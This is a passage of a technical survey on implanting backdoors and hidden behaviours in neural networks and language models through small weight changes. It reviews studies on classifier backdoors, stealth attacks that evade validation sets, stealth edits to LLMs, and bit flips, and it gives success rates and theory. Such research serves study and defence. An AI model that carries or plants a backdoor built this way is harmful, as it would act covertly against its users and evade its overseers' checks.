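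Each new token needs a different weight change, because the formula for Δ contains a, which depends on the current token. In the Mars test, the researchers recalculated the weights before every token. They first had to run the original model with the full prompt, so the method doesn't save any work. The equivalence is also purely mathematical, since the model never changes its weights while it runs. Dherin and colleagues describe the sequence of changes as a form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can be written that way. The regression experiments give better evidence for this comparison, because the changes pointed in much the same directions as those from actual fine-tuning.

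An implanted behaviour needs one fixed change to the weights that works for every token. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for the single change that best fits many of the token-by-token changes. They tested it on the smallest of these Gemma models, which has about a billion weights.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with a fixed weight change and no prompt |
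|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 4 invented facts | 100% | 100% |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

A fixed change can therefore replace some prompts very well and others poorly. For the invented facts, accuracy fell considerably when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the change. This is a serious weakness if the aim is a behaviour that works on new inputs. These scores measure only whether the change makes the model follow the instruction. A backdoor would also have to stay inactive without its trigger, which is harder than replacing a prompt that is always present.

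### Where the likeness ends

An alteration to a photograph only has to work on that photograph, but a weight change has to work for all inputs at once. Wu and colleagues add weight changes to adversarial training because an input change is the worst case for one example, while a weight change is the worst case for many examples together. Having to work for all inputs is the main obstacle to implanting a behaviour, because each ordinary input adds a condition that the new weights must meet. As the two-weight example shows, each condition can make the required change larger or push its side effects elsewhere.

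Yet the same spillover lets a backdoor work on new inputs that share the trigger. This works best when ordinary inputs have little in common with the trigger. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues argue that a small weight change is enough if the trigger is strong and sits in a part of the input that varies little, such as a blank corner of an image or a rarely used word. In a linear classifier, for example, if the corner is black in every ordinary image, its pixels are all zero, so the weights attached to them can change freely without affecting the output for those images.

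A weight change also persists, which on the whole helps the attacker, who has to act only once. Anyone who later adds the trigger sets off the behaviour, perhaps without knowing it. But a weight change has to work on inputs the attacker never saw, whereas an attacker who alters inputs can adapt to each one and try again after a failure. The owner can also examine a weight change or train over it, while an adversarial input may be gone once the network has processed it.

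A network usually has far more weights than input dimensions, so there are more ways to meet all the conditions at once by changing the weights. This helps implanting, at least by making suitable weights more likely to exist.

A language model's prompt consists of whole tokens, so nobody can shift one by 0.001, but its weights can change by almost any amount. Gradient methods therefore apply more directly to the weights than to the prompt, which also helps the attacker. The closest counterpart of a classic adversarial example in a language model may thus be a weight change rather than a strange prompt.

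A change to an input can be called small if people don't notice it. Changes to weights have no equivalent test, so any limit on their size is a convention. This leaves the attacker less constrained, but it also means that "small" has no natural definition for weights.

Rescaling makes it even harder to judge a weight change by its size. Wu and colleagues point out that with the most common non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function exactly the same. For a single unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, adding 0.01 to the outgoing weight raises the unit's contribution to the output by 1%. After rescaling, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and the same addition raises the contribution by 10%. The rescaling itself changes the incoming weight by 9 without affecting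 the output.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues limit each change relative to the size of its layer, and Yu and colleagues limit it relative to each weight. Relative limits deal with this kind of rescaling because changing the outgoing weight by 1% has the same effect in both versions of the network. However, they don't indicate how much behaviour will change. Rescaling doesn't itself make implanting easier or harder, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons of the absolute sizes of changes in different networks.

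The main practical obstacle to attacking a network through its weights is access. Anyone who can send a picture or a prompt to a network can try an adversarial example. To change the weights, an attacker has to alter the stored file, interfere with the memory of the machine that runs the network, or get people to use an altered copy. These are much harder than sending an input, and the difficulty may be enough to prevent the attack if the model is well guarded.

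Whether the size of the change matters also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can rewrite every weight could replace the entire network, so staying close to the original is mainly a convenient way to preserve its other abilities, and perhaps to avoid notice. An attacker who can reach only a few of the stored values has to make the attack work with few changes.

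## Backdoors installed in classifiers by small weight changes

Classifiers were the first networks in which researchers tried to install backdoors by changing the weights. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so researchers can easily count how often an altered classifier gives the attacker's label and how often it still gives the correct one.

### Getting one face accepted as another

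Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered a face-recognition network so that it would accept a particular stranger as a particular enrolled user. The network turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. If someone claims to be the football player Tom Brady, the system compares the list for their photograph with the average list for Brady's stored photographs, and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. The attacker in this scenario stands in front of a camera and cannot alter the picture, so the trigger is the attacker's own face.

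Dumford and Scheirer tried hundreds of random changes, each to 1% of the weights in one layer, and kept those that made the network accept the stranger as the target more often without making it much worse on other faces. The method used neither gradients nor the network's training data. They tested 150 pairs of stranger and target. For 38% of the pairs, the altered network accepted the stranger more than 15% of the time, while its accuracy on all other inputs stayed within 1.5 points of the original. For 15% of the pairs, it accepted the stranger at least 40% of the time, and in a few cases about 75%.

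These are weak backdoors, and the search failed for most pairs. Dumford and Scheirer are confident that more searching would succeed for any pair, but they didn't show it. They also seem to have scored the winning networks on the same images they used to choose them, which would inflate the results. But random weight changes usually do almost nothing, so it is notable that a few hundred random attempts produced a partly selective change for over a third of the pairs. The changes were small only in the number of weights altered, since a single weight could move by as much as the largest weight in the layer.

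### A limit on every weight

Garg and colleagues put a limit on the size of the change itself. They started from a trained classifier with weights θ and looked for new weights θ′ that minimise a loss with two parts:

H(f(x + T; θ′), y*) + λ · H(f(x; θ′), f(x; θ))

H is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's output is from a desired output. The first part is small when the network gives the attacker's label y* to inputs with the trigger T. The second part is small when the altered network gives the same answers as the original on inputs without the trigger. Because this part uses the original's answers rather than the true labels, the altered network should copy even the original's mistakes. The number λ sets how much the second part counts, and was 1 in the main experiments.

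They minimised this loss by projected gradient descent on the weights instead of on pixels, keeping each weight within ε of its original value. They used the original training set plus a copy of every example with the trigger added and its label replaced by the attacker's.

One test used a word-CNN, a small convolutional network for text, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a fixed word at the start of the review, and the attacker wanted reviews with the trigger to be classified as positive. The original network had an accuracy of 80.0%.

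| Largest change allowed per weight (ε) | Triggered reviews labelled positive | Clean accuracy | Length of the change, relative to the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 79.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.005 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 92.5% | 75.8% | 0.54% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 78.9% | 0.65% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.8% | 0.67% |

With ε = 0.001, the backdoor works about as often as chance, because roughly half the reviews are positive anyway. The score includes those reviews, which inflates the results in the middle rows. If every positive review kept its label at ε = 0.01, only about 85% of the negative ones changed theirs. Garg and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from untriggered negative reviews that the network now labels positive.

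Clean accuracy falls and then recovers as the limit on weight changes loosens. Garg and colleagues suggest that under a tight limit the network must trade clean accuracy against the reliability of the backdoor, while a looser limit allows it to achieve both. Consistent with this explanation, when they fixed the limit ε at 0.01, a larger λ brought clean accuracy closer to the original but made the backdoor less reliable.

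The limit of 0.1 in the fourth row had very little effect, since the reported percentages imply that the largest change to any weight was about 0.06 even with no limit. The difference of almost a point in clean accuracy between the last two rows is therefore probably chance variation between training runs, and differences of that size elsewhere in the table may be too.

Garg and colleagues also tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. All three were ResNets, convolutional networks that add each block's input to its output. The trigger was a small black square in the corner of the image, and the attacker's target label was "dog".

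| Layers | Original accuracy | Backdoor success, ε = 0.002 | Backdoor success, ε = 0.005 | Clean accuracy, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.5% | 18.1% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
| 32 | 92.3% | 36.8% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| 56 | 93.3% | 75.4% | 99.9% | 92.0% |

Deeper networks needed smaller changes to each weight. This would be expected if many small effects add up, as they do across the pixels of an adversarial example, because a deeper network has more weights to change and more layers over which the effects can accumulate. The total change was less small. For the 56-layer network at ε = 0.005, the vector of weight changes was 5.7% as long as the vector of original weights, about ten times the figure for the word-CNN at ε = 0.01.

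The experiments measured the altered network's accuracy but not its agreement with the original. When Garg and colleagues installed a backdoor in the word-CNN with no limit on the weight changes, its accuracy at separating subjective from objective sentences rose from 88.0% to 90.0%, so the altered network must have disagreed with the original on at least 2% of the sentences.

### Keeping each answer the same

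Zhang, Lyu and colleagues measured this agreement directly and tried to improve it. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Their method, logit anchoring, fine-tunes the network on poisoned data and adds a penalty for any change in the logits on ordinary inputs. The penalty is the sum of the squared changes, so it applies even when the network gives the same answer with more or less confidence.

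The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the full training set, starting from a clean network with 94.7% accuracy. Drift is the average penalty on ordinary images.

| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Drift in scores | Length of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 99.4% | 94.8% | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on the length of the change | 98.2% | 94.2% | 1.14 | 1.1 |
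| The same, with logit anchoring | 99.3% | 94.9% | 0.37 | 2.2 |

The three have nearly the same accuracy, but their drift differs threefold. The shortest weight change came with the most drift and the longest with the least. Constraining a network's behaviour therefore preserves its old behaviour better than constraining its weights. With only 640 training images, penalising the length of the weight change did reduce the drift from 1.39 to 1.16, but anchoring reduced it to 0.36.

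A shortage of data reduced accuracy more in the text experiments. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to classify film reviews, then gave the attacker just 64 sentences. Plain fine-tuning on these produced a backdoor that worked nearly every time, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.6% to 78.9%. With anchoring, it fell only to 84.9%. Preserving the model's other behaviour took many more examples than installing the backdoor.

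### Backdoors made by hand

Both Garg and colleagues and Zhang, Lyu and colleagues installed their backdoors by gradient training on triggered examples, while Dumford and Scheirer used random search. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can choose the weight changes without either method. Trained networks contain many units that respond to odd patterns in the input but have little influence on the output. Hong and colleagues made some of these units respond more strongly to the trigger and strengthened their connections to the score of the attacker's label, so that the trigger raised that score.

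A network can carry out such a rule because single units can compute logical operations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Other weights give "or" and "not", and any yes-or-no rule can be built from these three. This is harder in a trained network because its units are already used for other computations, so Hong and colleagues chose units that could be removed without making the network less accurate.

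The tests covered fully connected and convolutional networks, using two sets of digit images, CIFAR-10, and face images. The backdoors worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about three percentage points. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with 50 sample images, while poisoning the training data took at least 1,000 images to achieve a similar result.

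For CIFAR-10 and faces, however, they adjusted the trigger pattern instead of fixing it in advance. They chose a pattern that already had a strong effect inside the network, and changed only the later weights to carry that effect to the output. The longer version of their paper describes this as unifying adversarial examples and backdoors. The result is a real backdoor, because the weight changes connect the pattern to the attacker's label, but it is easier to implant than one triggered by a mark chosen beforehand. Testing the adjusted pattern on the original network is especially important here, because some of its effect may not depend on the new weights.

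The handmade backdoors also seem to have been more selective than those made by poisoning the training data, at least in the simpler networks. Hong and colleagues used adversarial search to look for unintended patterns that would set off each backdoor. In fully connected networks, the patterns they found worked on 44% to 97% of images when the backdoor came from poisoned data, but on only 13% to 19% when it was handmade. Chance alone would give 10% with ten classes. The gap was much smaller in convolutional networks and almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. A failed search doesn't prove that no unintended trigger exists, and this one did not systematically test patterns similar to the real trigger.

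### Replacing a narrow strip of the network

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, left most of the network unchanged but completely overwrote a small part. They trained a separate, extremely narrow network to recognise the trigger, and put it in place of an equally narrow strip of the target network. The strip was usually one channel wide, meaning it used the output of a single filter in each layer. The inserted network connects to the rest only at the end, where its output is added to the score for the attacker's label.

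For instance, suppose a picture of a car scores 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird", and the attacker wants "bird". Without the trigger, the strip outputs about 0 and the answer is still "car". With the trigger, it outputs 20, which raises the score for "bird" to 22. The same strip works in any network of the same design, whatever its weights, because it doesn't rely on what the network has learned. This weight change is like a universal perturbation, except that it works on many networks rather than many images.

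Qi and colleagues ran the replacement ten times for each design, and the table gives the median results.

| Network | Images | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
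| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.56 |

VGG-16 is a wide network, and the strip took up less than 0.05% of it. In the example that Qi and colleagues highlight, VGG-16 lost only 0.02 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much smaller loss than the median. MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones, has little capacity to spare. In a longer version of the paper from 2021, the accuracy of one ResNet-101 on ImageNet fell from 77.4% to between 59.0% and 75.1%, depending on which randomly chosen strip the researchers replaced.

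Accuracy falls because the network loses whatever the old strip contributed and because the new strip sometimes responds to ordinary images. The second problem grows when the trigger is harder to recognise, since a strip with so few weights can reliably detect only simple triggers. When the trigger was a photo filter that changed the colours of the whole image, the strip could not separate filtered pictures from ordinary ones very well. Qi and colleagues could then choose between an attack that worked 92% of the time but cut VGG-16's accuracy from 73.4% to 63.0%, and one that left accuracy at 70.2% but worked only 18% of the time.

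### A perturbation or just training?

The main objection to Garg and colleagues' result is that their method is ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, with a limit on how much the weights can change. They describe the method this way themselves, and Hong and colleagues group it with poisoning attacks for that reason.

Limiting the size of the weight changes also has less effect than it appears to. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a clean network on poisoned data always left its weights close to where they started, even without a limit. On CIFAR-10, the length of the change was 2.1, whereas a backdoored network trained from random weights ended up at a distance of 44.1 from the clean one. They argue that the two training tasks are almost identical, so good weights for the new task lie near the old ones, and training stops at the first good weights it reaches. Even where Garg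 and colleagues' limit did have an effect, it mostly reduced the largest changes to individual weights. In the word-CNN, a limit of 0.01 cut the largest change to about a sixth of its unrestricted size, but reduced the total length of the change by only a fifth.

The reply is that the same could be said of adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent on an image also lowers a loss step by step within a limit, but people don't call it training. A universal perturbation still counts as a perturbation, even though building one takes thousands of images. On this view, only the location of the new weights matters, not how someone reached them. Garg and colleagues' experiments show that backdoored weights exist within ε of the original for these classifiers, at least for a backdoor that works most of the time and reduces accuracy somewhat.

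This reply seems right that such weight changes exist, but the objection still weakens the analogy with adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are alarming partly because an attacker needs only one image and a few gradient steps to exploit a weakness the network already has. Garg and colleagues used the whole training set twice over. Their result could simply mean that networks are good at learning, and that a small additional rule takes only a small weight change to learn.

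The handmade backdoors show that the network need not learn the rule from examples. Hong and colleagues chose which weights to change by observing how the units responded, without training on triggered images. Qi and colleagues trained only the strip, not the network they attacked. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces chosen outputs on a given list of inputs, provided that the later layers can be inverted. A backdoor must also work on inputs outside the list, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

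But neither of these methods kept every change tiny. Hong and colleagues allowed an altered weight to grow as large as the largest one in its layer, and Qi and colleagues replaced weights outright. None of these studies made a backdoor that kept the change to every weight within a tight limit, as Garg and colleagues did, without training the target network. Large changes may also have an advantage. Hong and colleagues argue that random noise in the weights can wipe out a backdoor made of small, scattered changes, but they report noise tests only on their own backdoors, which survived.

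### Why success in classifiers may not carry over to language models

A backdoor in a classifier only has to raise one score. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Making it begin with a fixed word might be about as easy as making a classifier answer "bird". But to recommend a certain product wherever that suits the conversation, the altered model would have to keep up the behaviour over many tokens and adapt it to the context. None of the classifier experiments test whether small weight changes can produce behaviour like this.

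The triggers were also unusually convenient, as most were fixed patterns in a fixed place or one word at the start of a sentence. The studies did not systematically test inputs that nearly matched the triggers. In real text, the same word can appear anywhere, including in a quotation or as a misspelling, and a trigger could be a topic rather than a word. The photo filter gives some idea of how selectivity falls when a trigger isn't a simple local mark.

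Checking that nothing else has changed is even harder in a language model. A few thousand test images are enough to measure how well a network sorts photographs into ten classes, but people use a language model for translation, arithmetic, programming and much else, so a weight change could damage a skill that nobody thought to test. BERT is the closest of these networks to a modern language model, but Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested it only as a two-way classifier, and it lost a good deal of accuracy when the attacker had little data.

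Larger networks may be easier to backdoor. Deeper networks needed smaller changes to each weight in Garg and colleagues' experiments, and wider ones lost less accuracy in Qi and colleagues'. If these trends continued, a model with billions of weights could easily hold a backdoor. But that is a long extrapolation from classifiers, and results can differ even between small networks. When Wang and colleagues had five language models rewrite the weights of other networks, all five put a working backdoor into the simplest network, but only one succeeded on all three networks tested.

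## Why selective weight changes exist in large networks

Mathematically, larger networks should be easier to change selectively. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a unit tuned to one direction stays inactive on most other inputs. Large networks also have spare units, and one of these can be tuned in this way.

### Almost perpendicular directions

The d numbers that a layer receives form a vector in a space of d dimensions. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two such vectors, chosen at random, lies along an axis, their overlap is the other vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and the typical overlap is about 1/√d in size.

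The typical overlap between two random vectors is 0.58 in three dimensions, but about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the language model Llama 3 8B. At that width, an overlap above 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. If they can deviate from perpendicular by a small fixed amount, the number grows exponentially with d. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits this discovery to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993, and adds that even an exponentially large set of randomly chosen directions will very probably be almost perpendicular to one another.

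### A unit that stays silent

Suppose a unit's weights w point in the trigger's direction, and the unit outputs zero unless an input's overlap with w exceeds 0.5. The trigger's overlap with w is 1, so the unit responds. An unrelated input's overlap is about 0.016, so the unit outputs zero and the network's answer doesn't change.

The threshold removes much of the spillover in the earlier two-weight example, where an edit aimed at (3, 4) changed the output for (4, 3) almost as much. The overlap with (3, 4) is 25 for (3, 4) itself and 24 for (4, 3), so a unit with a threshold of 24.5 responds to the first but not the second. It would still respond to (6, 8), whose overlap is 50, but transformers usually rescale the inputs to these layers to a standard length, which makes (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical.

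### Spare units

Experiments provide evidence that networks have spare units. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) removed units one at a time from a 128-unit layer of an image classifier. Removing any one of 85 units changed none of the network's answers on 1,000 images. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers, and usually fewer than 1%.

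Tyukin and colleagues also trained 100 digit classifiers at each of five layer sizes and removed the unit that seemed to matter least from each. This had no effect on any validation image in over 90% of the networks with 400 units in the layer, and in over 60% of those with 10. They attribute the redundancy to over-parameterisation, having far more weights than are needed to fit the training data, but they don't prove when spare units exist. Even if one unit can be removed harmlessly, removing all 85 at once might not be harmless.

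### One framework for both kinds of attack

A year earlier, Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) analysed adversarial examples and weight changes together in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They consider the part of a network that makes a decision from a feature vector, the list of numbers computed by earlier layers. All feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

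Both theorems depend on how volume behaves in many dimensions. In n dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by s multiplies its volume by sⁿ. With n = 200, a ball with 95% of the radius has 0.0035% of the volume, so almost all of the original ball's volume lies close to its surface.

For adversarial examples, suppose that most members of class A fall inside a ball of radius r, that they are not too concentrated in any part of it, and that every point on its surface is within a distance Δ of a point with another label. Most members then lie near the surface, so a small change can push them into another class. The probability that a random input belongs to class A and has an adversarial example within ε + Δ is at least

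P(A) · (ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ)

Here P(A) is the frequency of the class, ν is the share of its members that fall in the region and get the right label, and C measures how unevenly they are distributed. If C stays fixed, the subtracted term approaches zero as n grows.

The second theorem concerns a "stealth attack", in which an attacker adds one unit to the network so that the network gives a chosen output on one trigger input. The owner checks the network on a validation set of at most M inputs, and the attacker knows M but not the inputs. The trigger's feature vector t is a random point in the ball, and the new unit's weights point in the direction of t.

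A validation input with feature vector v cannot set off the unit if its overlap with t is less than γ times the overlap of t with itself, where γ is a number below 1 that the attacker chooses. For any given v, the triggers that fail this test fill a ball of radius at most 1/(2γ). That ball takes up at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ of the space, and M validation inputs rule out at most M times as much. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least

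1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ

With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 validation inputs, this bound guarantees nothing in 10 dimensions but at least a 99.2% chance of success in 20. In 200 dimensions, the chance of failure is below 10⁻⁴⁷. To catch such a change by testing, an owner would need a validation set that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The change is small only in the number of weights it affects. The theorem puts no limit on the size of those weights, and Tyukin, Higham and Gorban note that units with a smooth response may need that response to be very steep. The result is quite different from that of Garg and colleagues, who kept every weight close to its original value.

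### From feature vectors to real inputs

An attacker needs a picture as the trigger, not just a feature vector. Tyukin and colleagues (2021) therefore add two assumptions. The attacker must know the radius R of some ball that contains the validation set's feature vectors, and must be able to find an input whose feature vector is close to a chosen point.

Let δ be the trigger's distance from the centre of the ball as a fraction of R. If the attacker hits the chosen point exactly, the guaranteed probability of success for large n is approximately

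1 − M(1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ√(2πn))

The subtracted term is again M times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with n. But if γ and δ are close to 1, the new bound approaches 1 for any fixed number of dimensions, whereas the 2020 bound could not exceed 1 − M/2ⁿ. This improvement requires larger weights. The new bound also covers triggers that resemble a picture the attacker chooses, with distances measured from that picture's feature vector.

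The guarantee depends heavily on the attacker's aim. The table gives it for 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3. The last column adds the assumption that validation inputs are random and not too concentrated in any small region.

| Miss, as a share of the trigger's distance | Guaranteed success, any validation set | Guaranteed success, spread-out validation set |
|---|---|---|
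| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | none | 88.6% |
| 15% | none | 53.3% |
| 20% | none | 14.8% |

Tyukin and colleagues then attacked real networks. They made 20 attempts on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.6% accuracy, adding a unit each time. In 13 attempts, the added unit did not respond to any of the 1,000 validation images. On handwritten digits, all 20 attempts succeeded when they added a unit, and 17 succeeded when they replaced an existing one.

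Reducing the number of feature dimensions in the digit experiment cut these successes to 10 and 8. Moving the triggers twice as far from the original pictures brought them back to 20 and 17. The theory predicts the direction of both effects.

They also showed 20 triggers to the digit networks as they were before the attack. The networks gave 14 of them the same label as the pictures they came from, so these triggers had no effect on the label without the attack. The other six already changed the label, as adversarial examples do, though not necessarily to the one the attacker wanted.

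### Real activations are not random

The main theorem holds however the validation inputs cluster inside the ball. Only the trigger has to be random, and the attacker chooses it. This partly answers the objection that a network's internal numbers are strongly correlated and so don't behave like random directions.

The objection does apply to the assumption that an attacker can reach any chosen point. In the CIFAR-10 network, an average image had only about 9 non-zero features out of 128, and no feature could be negative, so real images can produce only some directions. With nine dimensions and the settings of that experiment, the formula gives no guarantee even if the attacker reaches the chosen point exactly. The 13 successes are good evidence that the attack works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

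Tyukin and colleagues reply that their bounds may be conservative. Their other theorem guarantees a success rate of 33% to 67% in 200 dimensions when the trigger varies in only five of them. But it requires the validation data to be spread through all 200, which is doubtful when most features are zero.

### Measuring dimension in language models

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, used a measurement instead of assuming randomness. Their edits make a language model give a chosen response to one prompt. They present the edits mainly as a way to correct known errors, but an attacker could use them too. One unit detects the prompt from the model's features at the prompt's last token, and the unit's outgoing weights steer the model towards the response.

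How selective such an edit can be depends on how similar the features of different prompts are. Sutton and colleagues draw two prompts, x and y, at random and define the intrinsic dimension of the features as

n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ c)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the overlap and c is a chosen limit. When all feature vectors have length 1, the condition just means that the overlap of x and y is at least 1 + c, with c slightly negative. If one pair in 32 is that similar, n is 4. The −1 makes the scale match ordinary dimension, so that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n = d when c = 0.

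Suppose that a share q of all prompts sets off the detector. Two random prompts then both set it off with probability q². But if both are very close to the trigger, they must also be fairly close to each other. So q² cannot exceed the share of pairs that are close, which gives

q ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2)

This holds for any trigger, however correlated the features are, because the correlations are already included in n.

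One layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, has 4,096 coordinates, but its features had an intrinsic dimension of only 16.7, even after Sutton and colleagues re-centred them to raise it. At that dimension, the bound allows about one prompt in 460, or 0.22%, to set off the detector by mistake.

The detector also has to be extremely narrow. In its basic form, it responds only when the overlap with the trigger exceeds 0.995. With a threshold of 0.95, the bound allowed false responses to roughly 10% or more of the factual test prompts in most layers. If features were random directions, a threshold of 0.1 would have been enough. The picture of features as almost perpendicular directions therefore describes real language models poorly, and these edits are selective largely because they respond to so few inputs.

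In tests, the detectors were much more selective than the bound guarantees. Sutton and colleagues built 1,000 detectors for each of three models and ran them on general text. None responded to any of the 9,710 passages tested in Llama 3 8B or the 8,640 tested in GPT-J. In Mamba, a 1.4-billion-weight model with a different design, the average false positive rate was 0.016%.

Edits to early layers were less selective and failed more often to produce the chosen response. Intrinsic dimension was low in those layers and highest about halfway through the model, where the edits worked best. This pattern supports using intrinsic dimension to predict selectivity. However, Sutton and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the measure "provably determines" how editable a model is. The theorem gives only an upper limit on false responses, so a low dimension doesn't prove that an edit will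 cause them. The theorem also doesn't show that an edit can make the model give the chosen response.

Many edits can coexist in one model. Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 corrections into one extra block, and in each model at least 99.8% of the corrections that had worked alone also worked together. Between 0.02% and 0.08% of other prompts from the same collection set off a detector. However, this method adds new weights to the model instead of changing existing ones.

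In tests, changing existing weights in GPT-J did little damage to its other abilities. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 48.4% after each of three edits, and removing the old unit alone caused the same drop. But some of the other tests are uninformative because GPT-J is a weak model. It solved only 3% of the arithmetic problems, so an edit could hardly have lowered its score.

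### One prompt is not a trigger word

These theorems cover one of the four meanings of "implanting". They show that someone can add a chosen error on a single trigger input, which is much weaker than a backdoor that works whenever a certain word appears.

Sutton and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to change the response to just one prompt, and they did not measure whether the edits generalise. They expect edits that generalise to be less selective. In their tests, other misspellings of a prompt rarely triggered an edit made for one particular misspelling. Near-trigger leakage is therefore very low, but anyone using the trigger has to reproduce it exactly.

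For a trigger word to work in any context, a unit has to separate all the inputs that contain it from all those that don't. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, notes that the classical theorems separate one point from many others and don't apply directly to two sets of data. Some versions allow clustered data. Zhang proves a theorem for two sets with different averages and limited spread, but assumes that the coordinates vary independently, which is unlikely in a language model.

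Suppose that a layer's activation vector is the sum of 100 equally strong random directions in 4,096 dimensions, rescaled to length 1, and that each direction represents something about the text. If one of these directions represents a trigger word, the vector's overlap with a unit tuned to that direction is about 0.1, compared with about ±0.016 for text without the word.

With a threshold of 0.05, the unit would respond by mistake to about 0.07% of tokens, enough to affect about half of all 1,000-token documents. A threshold of 0.08 would almost eliminate these mistakes but miss about 10% of real triggers. With 1,000 active directions instead of 100, the trigger's overlap would be only 0.032, and no threshold would work well. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the same point more generally. Having room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions does not guarantee that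 they can be read when many are active at once.

A trigger word could still work if it produced a much stronger signal than the rest of the text, but geometry alone cannot show whether real words do.

### A validation set is not everything people will ask

Passing a validation set also doesn't prove that a change is harmless in use. The 2020 bound assumes that inputs are unrelated to the trigger, but some users may happen to write something very similar to it. This is a bigger problem than the size of the set, since in 200 dimensions the bound would allow more inputs than anyone could ever send.

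The guarantee for language models is also much weaker, because their intrinsic dimension is low. A false positive rate of 0.22% would mean 2.2 million unintended responses per billion prompts. The measured rates are far lower, but they apply only to the kinds of text that Sutton and colleagues tested.

### Existence and finding

The proofs of these theorems are constructive, so they give a way to find a suitable weight change as well as establishing that one exists. Once the trigger is known, a formula gives the detecting unit's weights without a search through weight space.

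The attacker still has to do some searching. For images, they must find a picture whose features are close to the chosen point. Tyukin and colleagues assume that this search always succeeds and leave open how hard it is in general, though they report no significant trouble in their experiments. Sutton and colleagues avoid this step by starting from a prompt and using whatever features it produces. They still have to search for outgoing weights that make the model give the chosen response, and that search sometimes fails.

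A behaviour that has to work on new inputs needs a different argument, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues provide for backdoors installed by training. Near the original weights, they show that the required change is approximately

δ = −ηH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, η is the number of triggered examples relative to clean ones, and H describes how sharply the loss on ordinary examples curves in each direction. Multiplying g by H⁻¹ favours directions in which ordinary loss is flat, as a backdoor requires.

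Distance also helps explain why training ends at backdoored weights near the original ones. According to earlier work they cite, the number of training steps needed to reach a set of weights grows exponentially with its distance from the original ones. But the formula is only an approximation for small changes, and they show that the change will be small only for a simple linear classifier with a strong trigger in a part of the input that varies little.

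This argument also relies on having triggered examples to train on. Someone who edits the weights directly has no similar assurance of finding a change that works on new inputs.

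## What flipping a few bits of the weights can do

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a bit flip changes one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker who relies on bit flips can change only a few weights and has little choice about their new values, since one flip can change a 16-bit weight to only 16 other values. Even so, researchers have used bit flips to break language models, change their answers to particular questions and make their behaviour depend on a trigger.

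### How a computer stores a weight

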